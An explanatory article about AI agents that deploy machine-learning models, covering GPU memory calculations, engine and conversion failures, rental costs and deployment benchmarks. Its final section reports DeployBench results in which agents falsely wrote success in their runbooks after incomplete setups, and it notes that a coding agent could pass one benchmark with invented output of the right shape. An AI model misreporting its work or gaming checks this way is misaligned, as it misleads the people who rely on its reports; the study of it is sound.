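# AI agents that deploy machine-learning models: hardware estimates, model conversion and the safety of generated serving systems

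## What an agent decides when it deploys a model

Deployment turns a trained machine-learning model into a running service that other software can call. A trained model is a set of files containing the weights (the numbers produced by training), some code for using them, and usually a page of documentation. To deploy it, someone has to put those files on suitable hardware, start a program that runs the model, and give that program a network address, called the endpoint, where it receives requests and returns outputs.

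Deploying a model has usually taken several people. *Flama* (2026), which presents a Python framework for serving models, describes the common pattern, in which a backend engineer takes a model from a notebook or training script and writes its input validation, error handling, health checks and deployment scripts from scratch. AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task by running commands, editing files and calling tools, can now do the whole job. The amount of this work has also grown, because many organizations are moving to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and running them on their own machines. Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026), in *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, attribute the move to the price of closed models at high volume and to concerns about data governance, vendor lock-in and control over model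 versions.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MADE*, whose system uses a pair of agents to deploy research models, define a finished deployment as six parts:

D = (E, W, f, σ_in, σ_out, A)

E is the software environment, and W is the model's weights. The inference procedure f prepares an input, runs the model and formats the result. The two σ terms form the input/output contract, which specifies in machine-readable form what the endpoint accepts and returns. A is the served API, through which other programs call the model. An agent can get any of these six components wrong. The definition assumes the hardware is given and omits running costs, access control and written instructions, all of which an agent also decides in practice.

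### One model from download to endpoint

Hugging Face's *Teaching a coding agent to deploy production endpoints on Amazon SageMaker* (2026) gives a worked example. Hugging Face runs the Hub, a large public repository of models, and SageMaker is Amazon's service for hosting models. A Hugging Face employee asked Claude Code, a coding agent running the model Opus 4.8, to deploy the small open-weight language model Qwen3-0.6B for an internal app. The agent did this once unaided and once with six "skills", which are instruction files the employee had written. Both runs produced a live endpoint. Two runs, judged by the person who wrote the skills, aren't enough to measure how much skills help in general, but the logs show the agent's individual decisions unusually clearly.

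The agent first decides which weight files to use and where to get them, a choice previously made by whoever picked the model. If it chooses the wrong files, the service runs a different model from the one it is named after. The source also matters for security. In the assisted run, the serving software fetched the files directly from the Hub at start-up, with an option enabled that let it execute Python code shipped with the weights, so using a repository meant trusting its code as well.

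The agent next chooses the software environment, which backend engineers have traditionally handled. The environment is normally a container, a package that holds a program together with the libraries and settings it needs, so that it runs the same way on different machines. Version mismatches mostly cause crashes. When the Qwen runs took place, for instance, much of the model-serving software had no working build for Python 3.13.

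The agent then has to choose hardware, which for a language model usually means a GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip that does many calculations in parallel. It must decide which type of GPU to use, how many, and how many copies of the service to run. If there is too little memory, the model fails to load or crashes under heavy use. A GPU that is too slow keeps users waiting, and one that is too large wastes money. Yuval Luria of Red Hat, writing in August 2026, says most platform teams have made this choice by intuition. A short formula gives the memory a model needs, but speed has to be measured, and AWS, in *Generative AI Inference Recommendation for Amazon SageMaker now available* (2026), says that finding a good configuration by manual benchmarking takes weeks. Both companies were promoting a tool at the time, which gave them a reason to describe the existing process unfavorably.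 The Qwen model was deployed on a single GPU machine that costs about $730 a month and is billed at the full rate even when idle. The unaided agent set up no alarms or automatic scaling, and the user had to remember to shut the machine down.

The costliest mistake in that run was the choice of inference engine, the software that runs a trained model on given hardware. The unaided agent chose TGI, Hugging Face's older engine, for which years of tutorials exist. The available builds predated the Qwen3 design, and the endpoint failed its health check. The agent tried a newer TGI version, which also failed, and switched to vLLM only after about 80 minutes and four failed endpoints, each of which incurred GPU charges. vLLM could load the published weights unchanged. Other engines require model conversion, which rewrites the model from its training format into one the engine can run. Conversion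 often includes quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time but loses some precision. Machine-learning engineers have usually handled conversion, and a mistake in it can stop the process or change the model's answers without being noticed.

The agent writes the serving code around the engine, which *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a teaching text, describes as the entry point for all outside requests. This code checks the input, runs the model, returns a structured response and limits how often each caller can send requests. The agent also writes configuration, often as infrastructure as code, which means files that tools read to set up servers, networks and permissions automatically. Backend engineers and platform administrators used to share this work. The settings include the longest input allowed, the share of GPU memory to reserve and the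 account under which the service runs, and some that look minor determine who can reach the model. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a scan for internet-reachable servers running Ollama, a popular tool for self-hosting models, and points out that such servers lack the central monitoring and access controls of commercial platforms. A careless network setting can therefore expose both the model and whatever users send it.

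The engineer who wrote the serving code usually also stated its contract. When the contract is wrong or incomplete, the calling program sends the wrong fields or misreads the reply. In the assisted Qwen run, the agent sent one smoke test, a quick check that software starts and answers. The endpoint returned the standard success code, but the reply was truncated because Qwen3 writes out its reasoning before it answers and reached the 64-token limit before finishing that reasoning. A script that checked only the success code would have passed the reply, but the agent flagged the problem and advised a higher limit in the calling app.

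In the unaided run, the README file did not match the scripts that worked. The scripts used vLLM, but the README recommended TGI, a different library, and Python 3.13. A colleague who followed it would have run into the same failure the agent had just spent over an hour getting past.

The last step is release, when real requests start to arrive. Gretz and colleagues, who work at IBM and Red Hat, divide the path to release into five stages. Small-scale testing checks whether the model and its first configuration work. Workload capture records what the platform will have to serve, and sizing replays that load at rising volume to find the best configuration. Pre-production compares the candidate with the previous version and with outside providers on real tasks, and production monitoring is used to look for changes. The assisted Qwen run did much less than this. It set up three alarms and automatic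 scaling between one and two machines, and logged one test request. That may be enough for a small internal app, but it would leave nearly everything about a busy service's behavior under load unknown.

### Recommending, preparing and acting

Products differ in how much of this they do without a person. The least automated kind recommends settings. Google Cloud's GKE Inference Quickstart takes a model and a speed target and uses Google's benchmarks to recommend an accelerator (a GPU or Google's own equivalent), an engine and scaling settings. For the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b with a first token within 300 milliseconds, it lists one NVIDIA H100 GPU at 13,335 output tokens per second, with a price per million tokens. It can also write the configuration file, which a person then applies. AWS's *Optimized generative AI inference recommendations* describes a similar service that benchmarks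 the user's own model on up to three machine types.

An agent that prepares a change goes further by writing the change itself and waiting for approval. Neo, an agent from the infrastructure company Pulumi, proposes edits to infrastructure code as pull requests, which colleagues can review before merging. According to Pulumi in *Neo's permissions model*, the strictest mode requires approval before Neo previews a change, applies it or opens a pull request. In Balanced mode, Neo asks only before applying a change, and in Auto mode it never asks. While investigating, Neo can open stored credentials and reach cloud accounts within the user's own permissions without asking, even in the strictest mode.

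Other agents make the change themselves. In *NVIDIA Run:ai Agent Simplifies GPU Provisioning, Job Management, and Troubleshooting*, Soper and Kolasani show a user requesting a project with a quota of four GPUs in one sentence, and the agent replying that the project exists. Another sentence starts a training job. Neither example shows an approval step. These examples cover GPU allocation and training, but AWS's *Installing Amazon SageMaker AI skills* describes a packaged skill that also helps Claude Code, Codex and other coding agents set up endpoints. Whether such an agent asks for approval first depends on its instructions and settings. In the assisted Qwen run, the agent asked before doing anything billable.

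The same product can operate at more than one of these levels. Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs running cloud services. In its Review mode, a person approves each infrastructure change, while in Autonomous mode the agent acts and then reports. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks before giving it more autonomy. Yet its documentation lists Autonomous as the default for incident response plans and scheduled tasks, and Review as the agent-wide fallback.

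Tools that recommend a deployment can also end up being used without human review. Red Hat's planner, Neural Navigator, turns a plain-language request into a deployment file, and Luria imagines agents requesting such files and starting endpoints on their own. Red Hat reports 95.1% weighted accuracy for the step that interprets the request. A person reading the file might notice the remaining errors, but without that review a misread request would become a running service of the wrong size.

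### Loud and silent failures

A failure is loud when the server will not start, the health check fails or the process stops with an error. It is silent when the service keeps running but gives wrong answers. The four dead TGI endpoints were loud failures, which took time and money but could not have been mistaken for a working service. The misleading README was a silent failure until someone tried to use it.

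*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a separate group from the one behind MADE, sorts 929 bugs from five engines by symptom. Crashes made up about 65% of all the bugs and 97% of those in setting up an engine. Of the 132 conversion bugs, 22 produced faulty model files, eight of them without warning. In one case llama.cpp, an engine for running models on ordinary computers, accepted a broken input file and wrote out a converted model without reporting an error. Another 121 bugs gave unexpected output during serving. The reports end in December 2024 and concern faults in the engines, not agents' mistakes. They probably undercount silent failures, because a bug enters the data only after someone notices it.

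Crashes and wrong behavior also differ in their causes. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of failures that users of open-source models reported, links crashes mainly to the environment and configuration. These are also the most common causes of wrong behavior, but 17.2% of wrong-behavior cases came from the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads.

Some silent failures would be obvious to anyone reading the output. *Ekka* (2026) collects 17 real silent errors from the engines vLLM and SGLang, including one in which Google's Gemma 3 produced garbage because its attention window was set to the wrong size. Ordinary monitoring might miss such an error because it counts responses and errors but does not check what the responses mean. *FailureAtlas* (2026) gives the example of an intermediary program that drops part of a conversation and returns a well-formed but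 invented answer, while the success rate at the level of web traffic stays at 100%. Human readers can also miss subtler changes. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) notes that providers offering a model under the same name may have quantized it, altered the prompts or changed how it selects words. An open endpoint or an idle GPU can also go unnoticed, since the answers can still be good.

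### What the evidence can show

Evidence about these deployments comes in several forms, and they answer different questions.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Whether a model should fit on given hardware | Speed and stability under real traffic |
| Benchmark | How often agents complete a fixed set of tasks | Anything the scoring does not check |
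| Case study | How one deployment went, step by step | How often the same thing happens elsewhere |
| Differential test (same inputs to the original and converted model) | Where conversion changed the answers | Inputs outside the test |
| Security audit | Which weaknesses a configuration or server contains | Whether anyone has exploited them |
| Incident report | That a particular harm occurred, and often how | How common it is |
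| Trial of a safeguard | Whether a check catches errors in the trial | Whether it works as well in daily use |

"Success" on a deployment benchmark can mean very little. The MADE benchmark counts a deployment as successful if the endpoint returns output with the right structure (types, nesting and format) for all five test inputs. Liu and colleagues deliberately exclude predictive accuracy because they want to grade the deployment, not the model. That is reasonable, but a deployment that damaged the model during preprocessing could still pass if its wrong answers had the right structure. More broadly, Shen, Huang and Dong (2026) note in their survey, *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, that a deployment success rate does not establish security, sustained availability or performance under load, and that tests provide evidence only about what they cover. Even the five-stage process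 from Gretz and colleagues, which measures quality and performance, leaves security and safety evaluation out of scope.

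## Calculating the hardware a model needs

An agent can estimate how much GPU memory a model needs before renting any hardware. The calculation uses a few numbers from the model's published configuration file and takes seconds on an ordinary computer.

### Weights, KV cache and the token budget

A model's weights take up a fixed amount of memory, equal to the number of parameters (individual weights) times the bytes used to store each one. A model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each needs 140 GB for its weights. Quantizing every parameter to 1 byte would halve this, but some published files mix precisions. Pandey, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* that Meta's 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 405B keeps several parts at 16 bits.

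An agent can also underestimate the memory a mixture-of-experts model needs by counting only the parameters in use at one time. These models use only a few of their internal sub-networks, called experts, for each piece of text, but all the experts normally have to be in memory. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses 8 of its 128 experts at a time. An agent that counted only its roughly 3 billion active parameters would expect 6 GB of weights at 2 bytes each, but the full weights take about 60 GB.

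Most of the remaining memory goes to the KV cache. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it looks back at everything that came before. To avoid recomputing all of that, the engine stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token of every open request. It does this in each layer of the model and for each key-value head, a component that produces one such pair. The memory per token is therefore:

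κ = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The factor of 2 is for the key and the value, and the head dimension is the length of each list. The formula works for the common designs, but some models, including recent ones from DeepSeek, store the keys and values in compressed form and need a different formula.

Whatever the weights leave free sets a limit on how many tokens the engine can hold at once. Lysenstøen (2026), in *SLO-Guard*, which presents a program that tunes vLLM's settings, gives this token budget as:

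K = ⌊α(uV − F) / κ⌋

K is the total number of tokens that fit across all open requests. V is the total GPU memory, u is the share of it that the engine may use, and F is the memory the model occupies. κ is the cache memory per token from the formula above. α is a safety margin between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 leaves room for error. The brackets mean rounding down.

Before starting a server, SLO-Guard checks its settings against this budget. It multiplies the maximum number of simultaneous requests by the maximum request length and compares the product with K. If the product is too large, SLO-Guard first lowers the maximum length, and reduces the number of simultaneous requests only if that is not enough. This avoids a crash at start-up, but a user who asked for long documents could get a working server with a much lower length limit, and a short test request wouldn't reveal the change.

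### A 70-billion-parameter model on two and four GPUs

This example uses a model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, 80 layers, and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128. It assumes that each GPU has exactly 80 GB, that the engine may use 90% of it, and that α is 1. It ignores activations, the temporary results the GPU holds while it calculates.

The weights take 140 GB. Each token in the cache takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, so a request of 32,768 tokens, the length of a long document, takes 10.7 GB. For a 128K-token request, the formula gives 43 GB, which is consistent with the figure of over 40 GB that *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) reports for a model of this size.

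Two GPUs have 144 GB of usable memory. That leaves 4 GB for the cache, or about 12,000 tokens. The model loads, but the cache can't hold a single 32,768-token request. An agent that compared only the weights with the memory would conclude that two GPUs were enough. Four GPUs have 288 GB, which leaves 148 GB for the cache, or about 452,000 tokens, enough for 13 such requests.

The two-GPU result is also very sensitive to the assumptions. A 1% error in the size of the weights is 1.4 GB, more than a third of the 4 GB left over. On four GPUs, the same error changes the space for the cache by less than 1%. NVIDIA's H100, a common data-center GPU, is sold as an 80 GB part, but Pandey and colleagues list its memory as 81,081 MiB, which is 85.0 GB. Two real H100s would therefore leave about 13 GB, enough for one long request after all. But the engine also reserves memory for activations and its own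 buffers, and if that reserve exceeded about 1.15 GB per GPU, the request would no longer fit. When the margin is this small, the agent has to start the server to find out whether the request fits.

The figure of 13 requests on four GPUs applies when every request is at its maximum length. Real requests vary, so Pandey and colleagues plan with the average cache size instead. They approximate it as the length of the prompt plus half the length of the answer, because the cache grows as the model writes. With prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 700, the same four GPUs would hold about 52 requests. An agent can calculate either number, but it needs information about the traffic to know which one applies, which is why the IBM and Red Hat process described earlier records real requests before sizing.

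### Counting the wrong heads

A model's configuration file usually lists the number of attention heads and the number of key-value heads. Attention heads use information from earlier tokens. In older designs, each attention head had its own keys and values, but many newer models save memory by having several attention heads share one key-value head. The example model has 64 attention heads and 8 key-value heads.

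If an agent uses 64 in the formula instead of 8, it calculates 2.6 MB per token, eight times the true figure, and 86 GB for a 32,768-token request.

| GPUs | Memory left for the cache | Long requests, counting 8 heads | Long requests, counting 64 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 GB | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 148 GB | 13 | 1 |
| 8 | 436 GB | 40 | 5 |

The four GPUs can hold 13 long requests but now seem to hold only one. An agent asked to provide for 13 would order about 24 GPUs, for instance to run three copies of the model on eight GPUs each. The service would run well, so nobody would have an obvious reason to check the calculation.

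Serving engines mostly size the key-value cache correctly. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* reports that vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM already account for shared key-value heads. It estimates that sizing the cache correctly for each model's design allows up to 7.4 times as many simultaneous requests on the same hardware. The risk is that the agent miscalculates the cache size before any engine starts, perhaps by using a formula from an older tutorial.

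The number of key-value heads also limits the benefit of spreading one copy of a model over more GPUs. vLLM divides the heads among the GPUs, but once each GPU holds a single head, any further GPUs store duplicates. By Pandey and colleagues' version of the formula, one copy of the example model holds 40 long requests on eight GPUs and only 47 on sixteen, while two copies on eight GPUs each would hold 80.

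### How far off memory estimates are

Pandey and colleagues ran the most direct test for serving. Their model adds a term to the calculation above for the memory that the engine reserves for itself. They compared its predictions with the cache capacity that vLLM reports when it starts. The average error was 3.5% across 11 configurations on H100s and 5.0% across 12 on the newer GB300. The error was largest for the DeepSeek models and Llama 405B, at roughly 5% to 7%, and below 3% for the smaller Llama models. These results suggest that an agent with the right inputs can size the cache well, but the test covered only capacity at start-up and didn't check how the server behaved once the cache was full.

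Most other work on estimating GPU memory concerns training. Training stores data that serving doesn't need, such as gradients (the corrections to each weight) and the optimizer's running records, and it has no KV cache that grows with users' requests. The error rates of training estimates therefore don't apply to serving, but some of the causes of those errors do.

*xMem* (Shi, Pezaros and Elkhatib, 2025) estimates how much GPU memory a training job needs without using a GPU. The program runs the first three rounds of training on a CPU and records each time the job takes or releases memory. It then adjusts the timing to match a GPU and replays the sequence through a simulation of PyTorch's memory allocator, the part of the training software that allocates GPU memory. Over 5,209 runs, the median error was about 4%, and on three larger models it ranged from 1.0% to 9.0%.

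They also tested whether the estimates were usable by running each job again with only the estimated amount of memory available. All 22 models in the main experiment had a median error below 10%, but for seven of them at least a fifth of the estimates failed. VeritasEst, an earlier program from two of the same researchers, had the same problem. *Accurate GPU Memory Prediction for Deep Learning Jobs through Dynamic Analysis* (Shi and Elkhatib, 2025) reports that VeritasEst had a median error of 5.46% on image-recognition networks, yet 13.59% of its estimates failed. An estimate that is only 2% too low still causes an out-of-memory failure, in which a job crashes or is refused because it needs more memory than it has.

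This lesson also applies to serving, and it is the reason for the α in SLO-Guard's formula. PyTorch's allocator also works the same way in serving. To save time, it requests GPU memory in larger blocks than it immediately needs, and it keeps blocks for reuse after the program has finished with them. Shi and colleagues give the example of a 20 MB block for 10 MB of data. Adding up the data sizes alone therefore tends to underestimate the GPU memory required.

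Different kinds of estimator tend to err in different directions. *GPU Memory and Utilization Estimation for Training-Aware Resource Management* (Yousefzadeh-Asl-Miandoab, Karimzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares three, again for training. Horus, an analytical formula, overestimated the memory of simple networks and erred in both directions on real models. FakeTensor, a PyTorch tool that traces the shapes of a model's data without storing it, consistently underestimated memory on 2,030 image-model configurations. Its median error was 1.16 GB, but in the worst 1% of cases it was off by at least 6.82 GB. It gave no estimate for many Transformers, the family that includes most language models. A fixed margin of 4 GB would have covered about 95% of the runs.

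The third estimator learned from thousands of synthetic networks to predict which memory range a model falls in. For the two more complex types of network, it chose the right 8 GB range 81% to 88% of the time. On real models it usually overestimated memory, and its largest error was on GPT-2, which contains a kind of layer missing from the training examples. This is a serious weakness for deployment, since people often ask an agent to deploy a model precisely because it is new. A formula that uses the model's actual dimensions seems safer for serving, provided the formula fits the model's design.

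### Why a model that fits can still be too slow

A server may keep running when its KV cache fills up. To free GPU memory, the engine removes some requests from the active group, deletes their cache and recomputes it later, as *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) explains. New requests may also have to wait for space. Users see a slow service, and an agent that checks only for error messages may miss the problem.

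Some systems keep copies of the cache in ordinary memory or on disk for reuse, but this doesn't always make up for a shortage of GPU memory. In a test in *LoomKV* (2026), 64 sessions shared 400 GB of such storage, and requests still had to wait when the GPUs' memory was full.

Even with plenty of memory, response time depends on how fast the GPU calculates and how fast it reads its own memory. In the first phase of a request, prefill, the engine processes the whole prompt together, and calculating speed is usually the limit. In the second phase, decoding, the engine produces one token at a time and has to read the weights again at each step, so memory speed usually matters more.

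Dividing the amount of weight data each GPU must read by its reading speed gives a lower bound on decoding time. With the example model on four H100s, each GPU reads 35 GB of weights per step. Pandey and colleagues put an H100's reading speed at 3.13 TB per second, so each token takes at least 11 milliseconds and each user gets at most about 90 tokens per second. Real servers are slower, and in the same tests, best-case estimates of this kind were off by an average of 40% for decoding and 57% for prefill. A much more detailed performance model, which includes the fixed delays between calculations, reduced both errors to about 9% on H100s and to between 17% and 20% on GB300s.

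*AIConfigurator* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA tool that relies more on measurement. The tool stores the times that basic language-model operations take on real GPUs, then adds them up to predict the speed of a whole configuration. Measuring these times takes about 30 GPU-hours for each combination of hardware and engine. The tool evaluated 506 configurations of one large model in 0.84 seconds, whereas benchmarking them on GPUs would take 99.5 hours.

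Xu and colleagues compared the tool's predictions with measurements from 960 configurations of TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's own engine, and 128 of vLLM. The average error was 7.8% for the time per output token and between 17% and 22% for the time to the first token, depending on the model and engine. The first-token figures exclude every case in which that token took more than a second, because the researchers treat those cases as outliers caused by abnormal queues. Users also face long queues when someone has bought too little hardware, so the published error is weak evidence of how well the tool would warn of an overloaded service, although the exclusion may be fair for testing a model of steady operation.

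Predictions were worse for DeepSeek V3 running on two machines, one for prefill and one for decoding. The average error in predicted total throughput (the number of tokens the system produces per second) was 25.49%. It fell to 13.19% for configurations that gave each user between 25 and 50 tokens per second, a comfortable reading speed.

Large prediction errors don't always lead to a bad choice. Pandey and colleagues used both their model and AIConfigurator to divide eight GPUs between prefill and decoding. In six tests, the typical error in predicted throughput ranged from 4% to 38%, yet both methods picked the best division every time. An error that affects all options equally doesn't change their order, and with eight GPUs there are only a few options to choose from. These tools look much more useful for deciding which configurations to try than for promising users a response time.

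The number of copies also depends on speed. In *FleetSieve*, Cheng, Zhang and Li (2026) tested a 31-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits, whose weights would fit on a single 80 GB GPU. They ran it on two, four and eight H100s per copy, using arrival times and lengths from recorded Azure traffic. Within their response-time limits, four GPUs per copy looked best, with a chat throughput of 1.65 requests per second per GPU, compared with 0.80 for two and 1.41 for eight.

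At a heavier load, the better choice changed to eight GPUs per copy. Four and eight GPUs per copy both served 11.27 requests per second, but only eight met the 30-second limit. The slowest 1% of requests took at least 46.4 seconds with four and at least 25.2 seconds with eight. An agent that looked only at memory or total throughput would have had no reason to prefer eight.

Larger copies also leave fewer GPUs for everything else. Cheng and colleagues then divided 16 GPUs between a chat service and a coding service. When demand was low, one large chat copy did as well as two smaller ones. At the highest demand tested, choosing the large copy reduced total throughput from 33.99 to 32.07 requests per second, and the share of requests served for the worse-off service fell from 85% to 72%. These results cover one model on one type of GPU, so the best number of GPUs per copy will differ for other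 models and GPU types.

### Finding settings by trial

Because calculation leaves so much undecided, an agent may try several configurations and keep the best. Some attempts will fail. SLO-Guard records the settings in use at each crash and then avoids similar ones.

Lysenstøen sorts attempts into four categories, one healthy and three failed. A healthy attempt starts and answers every test request. In a startup failure, the engine never reports that it is ready, typically because it ran out of memory while setting up the cache. In a preflight failure, the engine reports that it is ready but can't produce even one token, usually because two settings conflict. In a runtime failure, it answers a first request and then returns errors or drops connections under load. A health check therefore catches only startup failures, and a single test request can't reveal a runtime failure.

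The trial compared SLO-Guard with random search, which picks settings without learning anything. Each method made 75 attempts, 15 in each of five repetitions. All of them met the speed limits, and none crashed. The best response times were practically the same, at 466 milliseconds for SLO-Guard and 471 for random search. SLO-Guard spent more of its attempts on fast settings, an average of 10.2 out of 15, compared with 7.4 for random search. Most of that difference came from finding the right value of one on/off switch, which explained over 95% of the variation in response time.

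The trial can't show that learning from crashes prevents them, because neither method had any crashes to learn from. The memory guard may have prevented them, since it checks settings before the server starts. Lysenstøen raises this possibility but leaves testing without the guard to later work. The setup also made crashes unlikely. The model's 1.5 billion parameters took up only about 3 GB, at 2 bytes each, on a 40 GB GPU, and each attempt handled just five requests with answers of at most 100 tokens. A fair test would need a model that barely fits in GPU memory, heavier traffic and a comparison with and without the guard.

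An agent that writes its own benchmark can get it wrong, as happened during this project. The first version of the test program was supposed to send several requests at once, but it waited for each answer before sending the next. As a result, the server never handled simultaneous requests, and the best measured response times were about 40 milliseconds too low. An outside reviewer found the error.

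### What a wrong estimate costs

*H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) gives an on-demand price range of about $2 to $12 per GPU-hour for an H100 and cites a market median of about $3.39. The GPU marketplace Akash updated the page in November.

At the median price, the four GPUs in the example cost $13.56 an hour, or about $9,900 for a month of 730 hours. The agent that counted 64 heads and ordered 24 GPUs would spend about $59,400 a month, roughly $49,500 more than necessary. The extra cost also depends on how providers package GPUs. AWS's Capacity Blocks, which customers pay for in advance, offer H100s in machines of eight at $47.757 an hour per machine, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). The agent would then rent three machines instead of one, which would add about $69,700 a month.

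A long contract makes the error harder to undo. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At the March price, 20 unnecessary GPUs would cost about $412,000 over the year.

An agent that makes the opposite mistake, checking only whether the weights fit, would rent two GPUs for about $4,950 a month, half the cost of the correct choice. By the calculation above, the service couldn't accept even one long document. If someone submits one on the first day and reveals the problem, the wasted rent is about $160. If long documents are rare, the problem could go unnoticed for weeks, and the failed requests may cost far more than the rent.

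Adding two GPUs later may not be easy either. SemiAnalysis describes on-demand capacity for every type of GPU as sold out in early 2026, with customers unwilling to give up what they had. Ordering a few extra GPUs can be a sensible precaution in such a market, but the shortage doesn't justify ordering 20 too many because the estimate used the wrong number of attention heads.

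## Benchmarks of agents that deploy and configure models

In 2026 several research groups gave different agents the same deployment tasks and scored the results by a fixed rule. Some of these benchmarks test whether an agent can get a model running, while others measure how fast or cheap the finished server is. Their scoring rules differ too much to compare pass rates across benchmarks.

### Turning research models into endpoints

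Liu and colleagues built the benchmark M2ABench to test MADE, their two-agent deployment system. M2ABench contains 122 models from research papers and well-known open-source projects. Of these, 49 take text as input, 27 take images, 25 take scientific data such as proteins or molecules, 13 take audio and 8 take a mixture. An agent receives each model's materials as the creators published them and must produce a working endpoint.

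The experiment compared MADE with SWE-agent and OpenHands, two general-purpose coding agents. All three ran on the language model GPT-5.2 and had two NVIDIA L20 GPUs. The agents could submit an endpoint, see the evaluator's result and try again, but they couldn't look at the test cases.

| Agent | Models deployed | Success rate | Tokens used per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADE | 84 of 122 | 68.85% | 1.06 million |
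| SWE-agent | 67 of 122 | 54.92% | 3.38 million |
| OpenHands | 30 of 122 | 24.59% | 0.85 million |

The language model was the same throughout, so these differences come mostly from the scaffold, the software that lets the language model run commands and edit files. SWE-agent deployed more than twice as many models as OpenHands, so a success rate for "GPT-5.2" would mean little without naming the scaffold.

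MADE is designed for errors that show up long after the mistake that caused them. In one example, an agent chose the wrong script as the starting point for running the model, and nothing failed until the final validation. SWE-agent kept trying to fix the validation error and never reconsidered the choice of script.

To avoid this, MADE records whether the output of each deployment phase is absent, present or invalidated. The five phases are reading the repository, building the software environment, fetching the weights, writing the service code with its input/output contract, and testing the live endpoint. When a later phase fails, keyword rules pick out earlier outputs that might be responsible, and MADE invalidates one only if a manager agent confirms the suspicion. For instance, a GPU software error during testing can invalidate the container that MADE built several phases earlier.

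A second agent, the executor, does the practical work. An ordinary program compares each step the executor proposes with the record. It alerts the manager if the step relies on something absent or invalidated, would replace something still marked as present, or follows a run of failed attempts. The manager then writes a correction, which the executor can reject if it has direct evidence that the record is out of date.

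Liu and colleagues tested two parts of this design by removing them. With a single agent in place of the manager and executor, MADE deployed 34 models (27.87%). Without the step that finds the script for running the model and follows its imports to collect every local file it needs, MADE deployed 20 (16.39%). Both reduced versions did much worse than SWE-agent, which has neither feature. MADE's pipeline therefore depends on both parts, but other deployment agents may not need them.

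MADE failed on 38 models, 19 of them because it couldn't find or obtain the weights. The other failures came from missing packages or code modules (five), building the container (four), starting the service or handling requests (four), violations of the contract (four) and GPU software (two). The researchers had checked by hand that everything needed for deployment was available, so MADE probably failed to reach weights that existed. It accepts weights only from sources that the model's own materials specify. This rule may prevent some deployments, but an agent that took a similar file from elsewhere could deploy the wrong weights without anyone noticing. The 19 models never reached the later phases, so some might still have failed even if MADE had obtained their weights.

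Success on M2ABench means only that an endpoint's output has the right structure, so it is unknown how many of the 84 successful endpoints give correct answers. An image classifier that receives its color channels in the wrong order still returns a label and a score in the expected format. Liu and colleagues leave out accuracy because it measures the model. This is a good argument against scoring answers by whether they are true, but comparing an endpoint's answers with the original model's would measure the deployment. The benchmark already stores an expected output for every test input. The outputs taken from a model's documented examples could be used for this comparison, but those taken from training data could not, because the original model may also get those inputs wrong.

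The definition of success also requires the endpoint to run the model's own weights, but the scoring formula doesn't test this. MADE's pipeline enforces this requirement by design, but a general coding agent could in principle satisfy the formula with invented output of the right shape.

### Agents that report success too early

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter condition by requiring a real experiment to run. Its 51 tasks come from research published between 2008 and 2025: 25 in machine learning, 19 in computer systems and 7 in scientific computing. The agent gets the paper, the code and a new cloud machine without GPU drivers, and has 10 to 60 minutes to prepare the machine. The tasks mostly cover the software environment and don't generally require a model endpoint.

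After the agent finishes, a hidden program runs a short version of an experiment from the paper and checks the output. The researchers' setup scripts pass this check on all 51 tasks, so every task is possible. The researchers tested five language models, all using the OpenHands scaffold. Pass rates ranged from 7.8% to 51.0%, and 181 of the 255 runs failed.

The hidden program first checks for common problems such as crashes, missing packages and compilation errors, and this caught 82 of the failed runs. The other 99 failed only when it checked for the results of the particular experiment, so a general check would have missed them.

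In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent chose to stop before it ran out of time or steps. Each agent also had to write a runbook, a file recording the setup and whether it worked. Agents reported success in the runbook in 60 of the 102 cases and partial success in 32.

These counts also set a minimum for the share of success reports that were false. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, passed 26 tasks and wrongly reported success on at least 12 others. Even if it reported success on every task it passed, at least 31% of its success reports (12 of 38) were false.

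| Model | Tasks passed, of 51 | Failures after stopping by choice | Of these, reported as success | Minimum share of success reports that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26 (51.0%) | 12 | 12 | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 (47.1%) | 5 | 5 | 17% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 14 (27.5%) | 15 | 15 | 52% |
| Grok-4.20 | 6 (11.8%) | 28 | 11 | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 4 (7.8%) | 42 | 17 | 81% |

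Across all five models, at least 45% of the success reports were false. The three strongest models reported success in every failed run that they ended by choice, while the two weakest often reported that the setup was incomplete.

One of GPT-5.3-Codex's false reports concerned AdaLoRA, a method for adapting a language model by training only a small number of added weights. The agent installed GPU software and the project's own library, then wrote a test around a toy model. When the test passed, the agent wrote "SUCCESS" in the runbook and stopped. The hidden program then tried to run the paper's experiment, which adapts a real language model to a grammar task, with only 64 training examples and three training steps. The experiment couldn't start because the agent hadn't installed a required Hugging Face package, which the toy test didn't use.

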